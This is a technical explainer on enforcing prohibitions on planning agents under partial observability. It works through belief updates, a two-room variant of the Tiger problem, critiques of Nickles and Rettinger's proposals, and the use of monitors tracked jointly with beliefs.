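# Enforcing norms on planning agents through belief tracking under partial observability

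## What does the agent know, and what does a norm ask of it?

Norm enforcement under partial observability means holding a planning agent to rules when it cannot observe its situation directly. A norm is a rule that prohibits, requires or permits an action or sequence of actions, sometimes only in certain circumstances. The agent's sensors are noisy, so it plans over beliefs, which are probability distributions over possible situations. The agent's designer has to define the norm in terms of those beliefs, the record of the agent's actions, or both.

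The subject joins two older fields, planning with hidden states and deontic logic. Planning with hidden states developed in operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it to artificial intelligence. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and prohibition, supplies the norms. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Behavioral Norms* (Nickles and Rettinger, 2009) sketched several ways of combining the two, as material for discussion rather than as working systems. A designer can place a prohibition inside the planning computation, in a separate component that restricts the agent's choices, or in a filter over values the planner has already computed.

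### The model and the two rooms

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models decisions in which the true state is hidden and the agent receives only noisy observations. It has finite sets of states *S*, actions *A* and observations *Ω*. The transition function *T(s, a, s′)* gives the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s′*. The observation function *O(s′, a, o)* gives the probability of receiving observation *o* after action *a* has led to *s′*. The reward function *R(s, a)* gives the expected immediate reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by *γ^t*, where *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

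The running example adapts the Tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Here, someone occupies one of two rooms, left or right, and a norm prohibits opening the occupied room. The agent can listen, open the left room or open the right room. Listening has a reward of −1 and produces a report of "left" or "right" that is correct 85% of the time. Opening the empty room has a reward of 10. After the agent opens either room, the occupant moves to a room picked at random and the agent receives an uninformative observation, so it can never observe whether it has just broken the norm.

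In the original problem, opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. In the adapted version, opening the occupied room gives a reward of 0 unless the designer adds a penalty, which keeps the norm separate from the reward. Without a penalty, an agent that starts with no information and cares only about reward opens a door at every step, because listening would only delay the next reward. It expects a reward of 5 each time and breaks the norm on half of its openings.

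### From history to belief

The history is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. The number of possible histories grows with every step, and soon there are too many for an agent to plan for each one separately. The belief summarizes the history as a probability distribution over states, where *b(s)* is the probability that the current state is *s*, given the history. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, explain that this summary is enough to plan for reward because of the Markov property. Earlier events affect future rewards only through the current state, so two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same plan, as far as reward is concerned.

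Bayes' rule carries the belief forward. If the agent holds belief *b*, takes action *a* and receives observation *o*, its new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum in the numerator predicts the new probabilities from the old ones and the effects of the action. The factor *O(s′, a, o)* then corrects the prediction by favouring states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The prediction and the correction are both necessary. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, report that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction, which gives a wrong belief whenever actions change the state. In the two-room example, that mistake would leave the agent confident of an occupant's old location after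 the occupant had moved.

Listening moves nobody, so for that action the prediction leaves the belief as it was and only the correction does any work. The agent starts at 0.5 for each room. After one report of "left", the probability that the left room is occupied is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

A second report of "left" raises the belief to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.970, and a third raises it to about 0.995. If the second report is "right" instead, both terms in the denominator are 0.85 × 0.15, so the belief returns to 0.5.

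| Reports since the last opening | Probability that the left room is occupied | Probability that opening the right room breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| left | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| left, left | 0.970 | 0.030 |
| left, left, left | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| left, right (in either order) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each report of "left" multiplies the odds on the left room by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each report of "right" divides them by the same amount. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the two counts. An agent that has heard five "left" and three "right" has the same belief as it would after two "left".

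Kaelbling and colleagues reject the simpler approach of keeping only the most probable state, because an agent must also take its own degree of uncertainty into account. This matters even more when the agent has to follow a norm. If the probability that a given room is the occupied one rises from 0.51 to 0.995, the most probable state stays the same, but the risk in opening the other room falls from 49% to 0.5%.

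For some purposes, the exact probabilities in a belief do not matter, only its support, which is the set of states with probability above zero. A finite model has finitely many supports but infinitely many possible beliefs. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, ask whether an agent can reach a goal with probability one and enter forbidden states with probability zero. They can work with supports because the answer is the same for any two beliefs with the same support. Bonet (2009), in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited*, allows an agent to take only actions that are applicable in every state in the support.

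Observations can shrink a support. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example of a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the agent can recognise only the goal. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. The agent starts out equally likely to be on any of the other three squares. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares become 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. The move made the goal square possible, and the observation removed it from the support. In the two-room example, either report can come from either state, so the support still contains both states after three reports of "left", or three hundred. A test based only on the support therefore cannot distinguish a belief of 0.995 from a belief of 0.5.

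### Choosing actions by belief

A policy is a rule that says which action to take at each belief or after each history. The value function *V(b)* is the expected total reward obtainable from belief *b*, and the best possible value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V(b_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Here *b* with the subscripts *a* and *o* is the updated belief after that action and observation. The first sum is the expected immediate reward, and the second is the value of the beliefs that may follow, each weighted by its probability. The equation has no separate term for information, so listening has value only because it leads to beliefs from which the agent can do better.

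Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 100 for opening the occupied room, the agent has heard "left" twice, two steps remain and there is no discounting. Opening the right-hand room now has an expected reward of 10 × 0.970 − 100 × 0.030, or about 6.7. The occupant then moves at random, which returns the agent's belief to 0.5, so its best last step is to listen for −1, giving a total of 5.7. If the agent listens first, it receives −1 for that step. With probability 0.83 it hears "left" again, its belief that the occupant is on the left rises to 0.995, and it opens the right-hand room for an expected 9.4. With probability 0.17 it hears "right", its belief falls to 0.85, and its best last step is to listen again for another −1. The expected total is 6.6, so the agent should listen first. Kaelbling and colleagues likewise found that in the original problem, the optimal policy with two steps left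 starts by listening at every belief.

Such calculations are easy for two rooms but very hard in general. Finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard for a finite number of steps, as Chattopadhayay and Halder note, and undecidable for an infinite number. Planners for larger problems therefore compute approximate solutions.

### Policies as small machines

Although there are uncountably many beliefs, a small machine is often enough to represent a policy in full. A conditional plan specifies a first action and, for each observation that may follow, a plan for the remaining steps. Once the agent starts such a plan, its actions depend only on the observations. The plan's expected reward from a known state *s* is therefore a fixed number *v(s)*. Its expected reward from a belief *b* is the average of those numbers weighted by the belief, Σ *b(s)v(s)*, which is linear in *b*. For the last-step plan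 "open the right room", with the penalty of 100, *v* is 10 if the left room is occupied and −100 if the right one is, so the expected reward rises in a straight line from −100 to 10 as the probability of "left" goes from 0 to 1.

With a fixed number of steps to go, the best value at each belief is the highest of these linear functions. They divide the beliefs into regions, with one plan best in each. If the regions settle down as the number of steps grows, each can become a node of a finite-state machine, labelled with an action and with an arrow for each observation to the node that comes next. The agent then follows arrows and has no need to compute a belief at all. Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, evaluates such a machine by solving one linear equation for each pair of node *i* and state *s*:

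$$v_i(s) = R(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} T(s,a_i,s')\,O(s',a_i,o)\,v_{l(i,o)}(s')$$

where *l(i, o)* is the node that follows node *i* after observation *o*.

For the Tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues obtained a machine that keeps listening until one side is two reports ahead, then opens the other door. In the two-room example, this rule takes 2.7 listens per opening on average, and about one opening in 33 breaks the norm. Less accurate listening requires more memory, so when listening is right only 65% of the time, the optimal machine waits for a lead of five, which brings the belief to 0.957. A planner in *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs* (2025), working with reports that were wrong 15% of the time, waited for a lead of three. In 100 simulations, it opened the tiger's door once, after three false reports in a row.

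Not every POMDP has an optimal machine of finite size, as Hansen points out, and Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, put a price on the shortfall. In one of their examples a hidden object moves around a ring of *K* places, and the agent earns 1 at each step for naming its position. After the first reading, which reveals the position, each reading shows either the position, with probability *q*, or only the latest move. If no readings are lost and 2^*B* divides *K*, the best controller with *B* bits of memory falls short of the optimum by exactly

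$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\Big(1-\frac{2^B}{K}\Big)$$

With eight places, two bits, *q* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.95, that is 4.75 out of a possible 20.

### Three kinds of prohibition

Nickles and Rettinger define norms using a single marker for undesirable states. An action is forbidden if performing it always leads to a marked state, obligatory if not performing it is forbidden, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Norms can also be conditional. The policy language AOPL, the starting point for *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), has statements about whether an action is permitted and whether it is required, each with the circumstances in which it applies.

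What an agent must know to comply with a prohibition depends on what the prohibition covers. An agent can obey a ban on an action at all times, such as "never open the left room", without knowing the hidden state or the past. It can delete the action from its list and plan with the rest.

A ban on a sequence of the agent's own actions is different because checking it requires some record of past actions. Nickles and Rettinger use the example of doing one action twice and then another, where each step is allowed by itself. In the two-room example, the rule might be "never open two doors in a row". The agent knows what it has done, so its uncertainty about the occupant doesn't matter, but it can't apply the rule from its current belief alone. The belief is 0.5 both at the start and after a door has been opened, and opening a door breaks the rule only in the second case. Chattopadhayay and Halder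 give a language model only the current belief and deliberately withhold the log of past actions. Their design suits the pursuit of reward, but enforcing a norm about sequences requires some of the information in that log.

The norm against opening the occupied room prohibits an action only in some hidden states. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) give a traffic example of the same form in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, where a car must not move right if a cyclist is there but may be unable to tell. An agent under such a norm can break it without knowing, and it can also hold back when the action would have been allowed. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore count violations both against the actual facts and against the agent's beliefs, and the best decision can depend on which count is used.

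Any of these prohibitions can be a hard constraint or a penalty. A hard constraint must be met by every acceptable policy, whatever reward is lost. A penalty is a negative reward for breaking a norm, which other rewards can outweigh. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a parallel distinction in research on multi-agent systems between regimentation, which prevents violations, and regulation, which leaves them possible and uses sanctions to steer agents towards compliance. With a penalty of 100, the agent that waits for a lead of two still opens the occupied room about 3% of the time, and it is acting optimally by the measure it was given.

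## Which beliefs can a forbidden sequence of actions lead to?

Nickles and Rettinger wanted POMDP planners to respect bans on sequences of actions, but an agent's current belief doesn't include a record of the actions it has just taken. They propose, as one option, working out which beliefs the first part of a forbidden sequence can lead to, then making the last action unavailable or unattractive in those belief states. Their paper is a thirteen-page extended abstract with no experiments, and they express doubts about each of their proposals.

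They start from an ordinary POMDP, either written by hand or learned, and a list of norms written as logical formulas. They then change either the POMDP or the algorithm that solves it, so that forbidden sequences become impossible or less likely. They expect building the norms into the decision model as rewards and penalties to be much more efficient than having the agent look up its norms at every step. They assume a single agent and norms that all matter equally.

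### The marker V

The formulas come from deontic dynamic logic, which John-Jules Meyer introduced in 1988. Dynamic logic describes what is true after an action: [*α*]*φ* means that *φ* holds after action *α*, whatever the outcome. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective from 2019, traces the treatment of norms back to Alan Ross Anderson. In 1958 Anderson added a special proposition *V* to ordinary modal logic, to mark a bad state of affairs or a violation of the rules, and defined obligation in terms of it. Anderson's obligations concerned propositions. Meyer applied the idea to actions:

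$$F\alpha \;\equiv\; [\alpha]V$$

Here *Fα* means that *α* is forbidden, and this is the definition that Nickles and Rettinger adopt. Meyer's logic also has a law for sequences, in which a semicolon means "followed by":

$$F(\alpha_1;\alpha_2) \;\leftrightarrow\; [\alpha_1]F\alpha_2$$

A sequence is forbidden if and only if doing the first part leads to a state in which the second part is forbidden. Nickles and Rettinger give the example "never *a*₁, *a*₁, *a*₂". This norm holds if doing *a*₁ twice always leads to a state in which *a*₂ is forbidden.

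The law is only useful if the state after the first two actions can differ from the state before them. Suppose a designer of the two-room agent wants to limit eavesdropping and forbids "listen, listen, open left". If the logic has the same two states as the POMDP, occupant left and occupant right, then listening leaves the state unchanged, so "listen, listen, open left" is forbidden exactly where "open left" is forbidden by itself. The occupant may also be in either room after the agent opens one, so *V* has to mark both states for "open left" to always lead to a marked state. Every action then leads to a marked state, so banning this one sequence bans everything the agent can do.

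Nickles and Rettinger give the logic a larger set of states than the POMDP, which could avoid this problem. Two of the logic's states could then have the occupant in the same room but differ in what the agent has done. However, they do not know how the two sets correspond, and they list this as a shortcoming. They suggest annotating the POMDP's states with facts known to hold there. These annotations would not distinguish between sequences of actions, because the state "occupant left" has the same annotation whichever actions led to it.

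Meyer credits Ron van der Meyden with a more general objection to marking states. In the original logic, only the last state determines whether a sequence is forbidden, so killing the president may be forbidden while killing the president and then doing something harmless is permitted. In the two-room example, if *V* holds just after the agent opens an occupied room and stops holding one step later, then "open the occupied room, then listen" is permitted. If *V* instead holds forever, every later action ends in a marked state and is therefore forbidden, including listening.

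Logicians have repaired this in several ways. Meyer describes a later system in which an action is forbidden in the stronger sense if it takes the agent from an unmarked state to a marked one. This system works better with a separate marker for each norm, which shows which violation is still outstanding. Ju and van Eijck's *To Do Something Else* defines an action as prohibited if every way of performing it passes through a bad state at some point after the start. Van der Meyden labels permitted transitions between states "green" and counts a trajectory as green if every step in it is green.

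A POMDP with penalties avoids the objection without any repair. The reward *R(s, a)* penalizes the agent at the step where it acts, and later harmless actions don't remove that penalty from its total. But neither penalties nor van der Meyden's green steps can express "never *a*₁, *a*₁, *a*₂" unless the states record something about the past. Each step of that sequence is allowed by itself, so every step is green and none is penalized.

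### From a complex action to its runs

A norm may cover many sequences. Nickles and Rettinger's language combines atomic actions into complex ones through sequence, choice, simultaneous performance, conditions and negation. To enforce a ban on a complex action, they first have to list the sequences of atomic actions that count as performing it.

They use Meyer's traces for this. A trace is an infinite sequence of steps, and each step is a set of atomic actions performed together. The meaning of an atomic action *a* is the set of all traces whose first step includes *a*, whatever follows. For a choice between two actions, Meyer takes the union of their sets of traces, and for performing them simultaneously, the intersection. Nothing can follow an infinite trace, so to define a sequence of two actions, Meyer cuts each trace of the first down to its significant part, the shortest beginning after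 which anything may happen, and attaches the second action there.

Negation works on the same sets. An agent can refrain from "*α*₁ then *α*₂" by refraining from *α*₁, or by doing *α*₁ and then refraining from *α*₂. Meyer explains that the traces are infinite because this gives a manageable account of doing something other than a given action.

Nickles and Rettinger call each sequence of atomic actions in the resulting set a run. "Listen, listen, open left" has one run. "Listen, then either listen or open right, then open left" has two, and "any two actions, then open left" has nine in the two-room example. The language has no operator for repetition, so a single formula cannot express a ban on opening the left room twice with any number of listens in between.

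A ban on one atomic action needs none of this. Nickles and Rettinger replace the reward for that action with a negative number in every state. They would have liked to be able to send the agent to an impossible state instead, but every action in a POMDP must lead to some state. A negative reward only penalizes the action, so it is weaker than the hard constraints described in their introduction.

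### Cutting the run out of a finished policy

The paper makes three proposals for longer sequences. The first takes an optimal policy that ignores the norm, represented as a finite-state machine, and removes the forbidden path. For example, when the path *a*₁, *a*₁, *a*₂ is removed from a small machine, the agent halts where it would have performed *a*₂.

They recognize the main fault, which is that nothing prevents the agent from starting the forbidden sequence. It does *a*₁ twice and then has no action left to take. They considered sending it to a random node of the machine instead, but concluded that this would be no better.

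The two-room example shows how bad this can be. With a penalty of 100 for opening the occupied room, the machine that waits for a lead of two always listens at least twice before opening the left room, so a ban on "listen, listen, open left" stops it from ever opening that room. The agent halts permanently as soon as "right" is two reports ahead. Half of the time this happens before it has opened anything, and on average it opens one room before halting.

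To comply sensibly, the agent would have to plan ahead at its second step. It may open the left room after one listen but not after two in a row. More listening doesn't help, because its last two actions will still be listens, so it would have to open the right room before it could open the left one. A policy that takes this into account may differ from the original well before the forbidden action, and deleting parts of the old machine won't produce it.

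### Blocking the last action at certain beliefs

The second proposal is the one that uses beliefs. Write *τ(b, a, o)* for the belief that results from belief *b* after action *a* and observation *o*. The beliefs in which the agent may find itself after doing *a*₁ twice are

$$B_{a_1\circ a_1} = \{\,\tau(\tau(b_0,a_1,o_1),a_1,o_2)\,\}$$

for all possible observations *o*₁ and *o*₂ and all initial beliefs *b*₀. The planner computes the optimal value function as if there were no norm. When the agent acts, it updates its belief as usual, and if it arrives at a belief in this set and the best action is *a*₂, it does something else.

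Nickles and Rettinger call this "rather unconvincing", because it has the same fault as the first proposal. They prefer a variant that takes effect while the planner is still searching for the optimal value function. It extends the set by one step, to the beliefs the agent may hold after the complete run *a*₁, *a*₁, *a*₂, and reduces their values. The value of a belief includes the values of the beliefs that may follow, so the reduction also affects earlier decisions and can keep the agent from starting the sequence, which is an advantage over any change made to a finished plan.

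Both versions assume that the agent's belief shows whether it has performed the run. In the two-room example it does not. An agent that starts at 0.5 and listens twice may hear "left" twice, "right" twice, or one of each in either order. Its probability that the left room is occupied is then 0.970, 0.030 or 0.5, so

$$B_{\text{listen}\circ\text{listen}} = \{0.970,\; 0.5,\; 0.030\}$$

The set contains the starting belief of 0.5, so the agent may not open the left room on its first move, before it has listened. It also may not open the left room just after opening either room, because its belief is 0.5 again. The norm itself allows opening the left room in both cases.

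The rule also misses violations. A formula that holds in every state forbids the sequence wherever it begins, so the norm applies to any three consecutive actions. But the set *B* contains only beliefs the agent can reach in two listens from an initial belief. The table compares the norm with the rule when 0.5 is the only initial belief.

| Listens since the last opening | Possible probabilities that the left room is occupied | Does opening the left room break the norm? | Where the rule blocks it |
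|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | no | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.85, 0.15 | no | nowhere |
| 2 | 0.970, 0.5, 0.030 | yes | at all three |
| 3 | 0.995, 0.85, 0.15, 0.005 | yes | nowhere |
| 4 | 0.999, 0.970, 0.5, 0.030, 0.001 | yes | 0.970, 0.5, 0.030 |

An agent that has listened three times can open the left room freely, even though its last three actions are the forbidden ones. Treating every belief that the agent can hold as a possible starting point would close this gap, but it would also make the left room always forbidden. One "left" and one "right" cancel out, so two listens can lead from any belief back to itself, and the set would then contain every belief.

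In the example as it stands, wrongly blocking the left room doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the right room is just as good at 0.5. It reduces the reward substantially if the rooms differ. Suppose the left room is worth 10 when it is empty and the right room only 2, with no penalty for opening an occupied room. The best policy is to open the left room at every step, for an average reward of 5. This policy complies with the norm, since it never listens. If the rule blocks the left room at 0.5, the agent's best option is to listen once and then open the more promising room, for an average of about 2 per step. An agent that keeps its old values and takes the next best action opens the right room every time, for an average of 1.

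### Lowering values instead

The variant with reduced values has a different problem. After the complete run "listen, listen, open left", the agent's belief is always 0.5, so the planner reduces the value of that belief only. But every other opening also leads to 0.5. The reduction therefore penalizes opening either room, whatever the agent did before, and also listening when two reports cancel out.

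Changing the size of the reduction cannot fix this. With the reduced values, the decision problem is symmetric between left and right, because the belief 0.5 is its own mirror image. Opening the left room after two reports of "right", which the norm forbids, therefore has the same value as opening the right room after two reports of "left", which the norm allows. A small reduction deters neither action, and one large enough to deter the first also deters the second.

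Exact planners would also have trouble storing such a change. They store values as the upper surface of a set of linear functions, which is always convex, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out. Lowering the value at 0.5 but not at neighbouring beliefs makes the function non-convex, so no set of linear functions can represent it. The planner would have to keep a separate list of exceptions, or lower the values across a whole region of beliefs and so affect still more lawful conduct.

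### Why the belief loses the run

This happens because beliefs keep only the information that bears on future rewards, which is also what makes them so useful for planning. Whether the agent has listened twice is a fact about the past that isn't needed to plan for reward.

No repair that depends only on the belief can work. The belief is 0.5 at the start, when the agent may open the left room, and it is 0.5 again after one "left" and one "right" report, when the agent may not. A rule based on the belief alone must treat both cases the same way, so it is wrong in one of them. Two listens produce different reports 25.5% of the time, so the second case is not rare. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the two beliefs are exactly equal.

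Ju and van Eijck require that deeds, once done, "remain done forever", so an agent that has performed an action will always have performed it. Beliefs do not have this property, since a later report can undo the whole effect of an earlier one. Ju and van Eijck find a similar loss of history in Meyer's logic. Meyer first gives each action a set of traces that record its steps, then turns each set into a relation between starting states and end states, which drops the steps. Nickles and Rettinger's second proposal also drops the steps when it replaces the run *a*₁, *a*₁ with the set of beliefs that it leads to.

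The example depends partly on its numbers. Suppose that listening is right 85% of the time when the occupant is on the left but only 80% of the time when the occupant is on the right. One "left" and one "right" then bring the belief to about 0.44 instead of 0.5, so the agent can tell from its belief that it has listened. The rule then no longer blocks the left room at the start, but it still misses the violation after three listens. Because an opening resets the belief to 0.5 regardless of the sensor's accuracy, the variant with reduced values still penalizes the agent for every opening.

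Nickles and Rettinger discuss a related difficulty in another part of their paper. Besides enforcing norms, they want to use logical knowledge to correct the agent's beliefs. If the designer knows that *ψ* always holds after action *a*, the agent can respond to doing *a* by setting the probability of every state that contradicts *ψ* to zero and rescaling the rest. For example, if the occupant always went to the left room after an opening, the agent could rule out the right one. They note that this works only for atomic actions and would be harder to extend to sequences, because a POMDP describes transitions between states and keeps no history of actions. They do not apply this point to their own set of reachable beliefs a few pages later.

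### Lowering the value of policy nodes

The third proposal works on the nodes of a policy machine instead of on beliefs. It uses Hansen's policy search method, in which each node *i* has a value vector *v*ᵢ*(s)*. During the search, Nickles and Rettinger follow the forbidden run through the current machine, find the node where it ends, and lower that node's vector. This lowers the value of the whole machine, and they assume that the next search step will produce a machine that comes closer to obeying the norm.

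This fits the way planners store values. A lowered vector is still a vector, so the value function keeps its shape, and Hansen's method can easily build a new machine from the changed set of vectors. But Nickles and Rettinger say that only extensive experiments could show whether the approach makes sense in a concrete case.

Such experiments would have to test whether the change lasts. Hansen's algorithm alternates between evaluating the current machine and improving it by comparing its vectors with new ones. Whenever it changes a node, it evaluates the machine again using only the POMDP's own rewards. This removes the reduction, and the next improvement may bring back the forbidden run. The planner would have to lower the vectors again in each round. Hansen's proof that every improvement yields a machine at least as good at every belief would then no longer apply, because it assumes that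 the vectors are the machine's true values.

Like a belief, a node may not show which run led to it. In the two-room machine that waits for a lead of two, the agent is at the same node at the start, after every opening, and whenever the reports are tied. The run "listen, listen, open left" also ends at this node, so if the planner lowers the node's vector, it lowers the value of starting the task.

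Nickles and Rettinger also describe the proposal slightly differently, as lowering the vectors for actions within the forbidden sequence. This allows a better choice for this norm, because the planner can lower the vector of the node labelled "open left". The agent reaches that node only after at least two listens, so no lawful conduct passes through it.

That is true of this norm and this machine, but not in general. Suppose the norm were "never listen three times in a row". If the agent hears "left" and then "right", its first and third listens both happen at the starting node. The first is allowed and the third is forbidden, but the node has only one vector. The agent with no penalty is a simpler example. A machine with a single node is optimal for it, and the agent opens the left room and returns to that node each time. Under the norm "never open two doors in a row", its first opening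 is allowed and its second is forbidden, but both happen at the same node.

This merging is deliberate. Kaelbling and colleagues obtain their compact machines by treating all nodes that stand for the same future plan as one. Hansen's algorithm similarly can combine several existing nodes during the search if a new vector is at least as good as each of their vectors in every state. Neither method distinguishes nodes by how the agent reached them, since that makes no difference to future reward. A planner could keep lawful and forbidden histories apart only if something made it treat their futures as different.

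### If the agent also records its actions

Nickles and Rettinger say that the second proposal requires them to "keep track of actions" while they update the belief, provided that the planning algorithm allows this. Read more charitably, they may have meant that the agent should record its recent actions alongside its belief and block *a*₂ only when that record ends in *a*₁, *a*₁. The counterexample then fails, because an agent at 0.5 may open the left room if it has not listened, but not if it has just listened twice.

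On this reading, though, the set of reachable beliefs is unnecessary. If the last two recorded actions were listens, opening the left room breaks the norm whatever the belief is. Checking the belief as well can only do harm, because after three listens the belief lies outside the set and the agent would allow a violation. The paper's formulas also count against this reading, since the definition of the set and the test for blocking *a*₂ both refer to beliefs and never to a record. The counterexample therefore applies to the proposal as written, although the intended proposal may have been better.

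How a planner can use a record of past actions depends on its algorithm. A planner that searches forward through possible histories already has each sequence of actions available. Value iteration works backwards from the last step and calculates values for beliefs without reference to the histories that led to them. To use a record, it has to assign values to combinations of belief and record, so that a belief of 0.5 after no listens and a belief of 0.5 after two listens are separate situations with separate values.

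Once they are separate, the variant with reduced values works as intended, because the penalty applies only to "open left" after two listens. The ban on a sequence has become a ban on a single action in certain situations, so the negative reward that Nickles and Rettinger use for atomic actions is enough to discourage it. The record can also be very short. For this norm, the agent only needs to know whether it has listened zero, one, or at least two times since it last opened a room. A monitor, a small automaton that runs alongside the belief, can keep that count.

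## How can the agent keep track of how far a forbidden sequence has gone?

A monitor supplies the record of past actions that a belief lacks. It has a finite set of states *Q*, a starting state and a function *δ* that gives the next state. If the norm concerns only the agent's own actions, *δ(q, a)* depends on the current monitor state *q* and the agent's latest action *a*. The monitor for "never listen, listen, open left" has four states, and the table gives the state that follows each action.

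| Monitor state | After "listen" | After "open left" | After "open right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no listen just made | one listen | no listen just made | no listen just made |
| one listen | two or more | no listen just made | no listen just made |
| two or more | two or more | violated | no listen just made |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

A third listen leaves the monitor at "two or more", so it detects the violation that the set of reachable beliefs missed. Loops like this one also make it easy to ban opening the left room twice with any number of listens in between, which Nickles and Rettinger's language could not express in a single formula. The monitor for this ban only has to record whether the last room the agent opened was the left one.

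The violated state in the table is permanent, which suits a hard constraint. A designer who wants to penalize each violation separately can reset the monitor to "no listen just made" and attach the penalty to that step. Either way, only the step that completes the sequence counts as a violation, so later harmless actions remain allowed.

### Planning over pairs

The agent now plans over pairs of belief and monitor state, and the Bellman equation becomes

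$$V(b,q) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) - c(q,a) + \gamma\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V\big(b_{a,o},\,\delta(q,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here *c(q, a)* is the penalty if action *a* takes the monitor from *q* to "violated", and zero otherwise. Under a hard constraint, the planner leaves such actions out of the maximum. The observation changes the belief but not the monitor's state, because the agent knows which actions it has taken.

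The false alarm at belief 0.5 disappears. At the start the agent is at (0.5, no listen just made) and may open the left room. After one report of "left" and one of "right", it is at (0.5, two or more listens just made), and opening the left room is forbidden. When the left room is worth 10 and the right room 2, the agent can again open the left room at every step. The rule based on beliefs alone had prevented this.

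Planning over pairs also makes the agent look ahead. Suppose that both rooms are worth 10, the penalty for opening the occupied one is 20, two steps remain without discounting, and the agent has listened once and heard "right". Without the norm, its best choice is to listen again, for an expected total of 5.5, because a second "right" would make the left room a safe choice. Under the norm, the agent may not open the left room after a second listen, so it could only keep listening, for a total of −2. It therefore opens the left room at once for an expected 5.5, then listens for −1, which gives a total of 4.5.

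For each monitor state, the value function is again the maximum of a set of linear functions of the belief. An exact planner can keep one such set per monitor state, so it doesn't have to lower the value at a single belief.

### When the monitor's state is uncertain

Some norms depend on events the agent cannot observe. Suppose a robot gives medicine to a patient and must not give a second dose if the patient swallowed the first. The monitor should move to "second dose forbidden" when the patient swallows a dose, but the robot may not know whether that happened. The robot then has to treat the monitor state as part of the hidden state.

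Let *ℓ(s, a, s′)* be the set of relevant facts that are true of a step, such as "the patient swallowed a dose". The monitor's next state is now *δ(q, ℓ(s, a, s′))*. The product of the POMDP and the monitor is a larger POMDP whose states are pairs *(s, q)*, and the agent holds a joint belief over them:

$$b'(s',q') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\displaystyle\sum_{(s,q)\,:\,\delta(q,\,\ell(s,a,s'))=q'} T(s,a,s')\,b(s,q)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

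This is the ordinary belief update, except that the sum for *q′* includes only the earlier pairs from which the step would have taken the monitor to *q′*.

In the example, the patient swallows the first dose with probability 0.8, so the prediction puts 0.8 on "second dose forbidden". The robot then looks at the cup. It sees an empty cup with probability 0.9 if the patient swallowed the dose and 0.3 if not. After an empty cup, the probability that a second dose is forbidden is

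$$\frac{0.9\times 0.8}{0.9\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.2}=\frac{0.72}{0.78}\approx 0.923$$

If the cup is not empty, the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.14), or about 0.364. If the robot gives a second dose after seeing an empty cup, the monitor enters "violated" with probability 0.923. If a nurse later finds the first dose under the pillow, that probability falls to zero. Later evidence can therefore change what a joint belief implies about past violations as well as about the present.

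### Why the two beliefs have to be joint

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that an agent can fail to track the monitor correctly if it keeps a separate belief about the monitor and updates it with a classifier's estimate of what has just happened. A reward machine is an automaton that gives rewards for sequences of events, so a monitor with penalties is a simple case. They prove that a task with a reward machine and uncertain events is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs of environment state and machine state.

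Their smallest counterexample has two possible hidden states, equally likely at first, and the state never changes. The machine moves forward permanently if the hidden state is the first one. Each observation either reveals the hidden state or carries no information. After one uninformative observation, the machine has moved with probability 0.5. If the next observation reveals the second state, the machine cannot have moved, and the correct probability is zero. Updating the belief about the machine separately from the belief about the hidden state can never lower the probability to zero, because the machine has no arrow leading back. A joint belief contains the pairs "first state, moved" and "second state, not moved", and the observation eliminates the first pair.

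Separate updates also count the same evidence repeatedly. In another of their examples, a robot digs in a cell that it thinks contains gold with probability 0.3. After *k* digs, the separate update puts the probability of having found gold at 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.76 after four. The correct probability remains 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold.

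The consequences depend on the norm. If the mistaken probability builds up in "violated" or "forbidden", the agent becomes too cautious. If it builds up in "duty done", the agent neglects the duty. In one experiment, for example, a cleaning agent had to make sure three kitchen chores were done. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The agent wandered around outside the kitchen until its estimate for all of them was close to 1, and never went in to do the work.

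Tracking only the most likely monitor state is worse for prohibitions. In a driving task, Li and colleagues penalized running a red light, but the agent could not see the light when reversing into the intersection. The light was red less than half the time, so an agent that tracked only the most likely state always concluded that it had not broken the rule. It learned to reverse through the intersection, even on red. Agents that tracked the probability of a violation waited for green.

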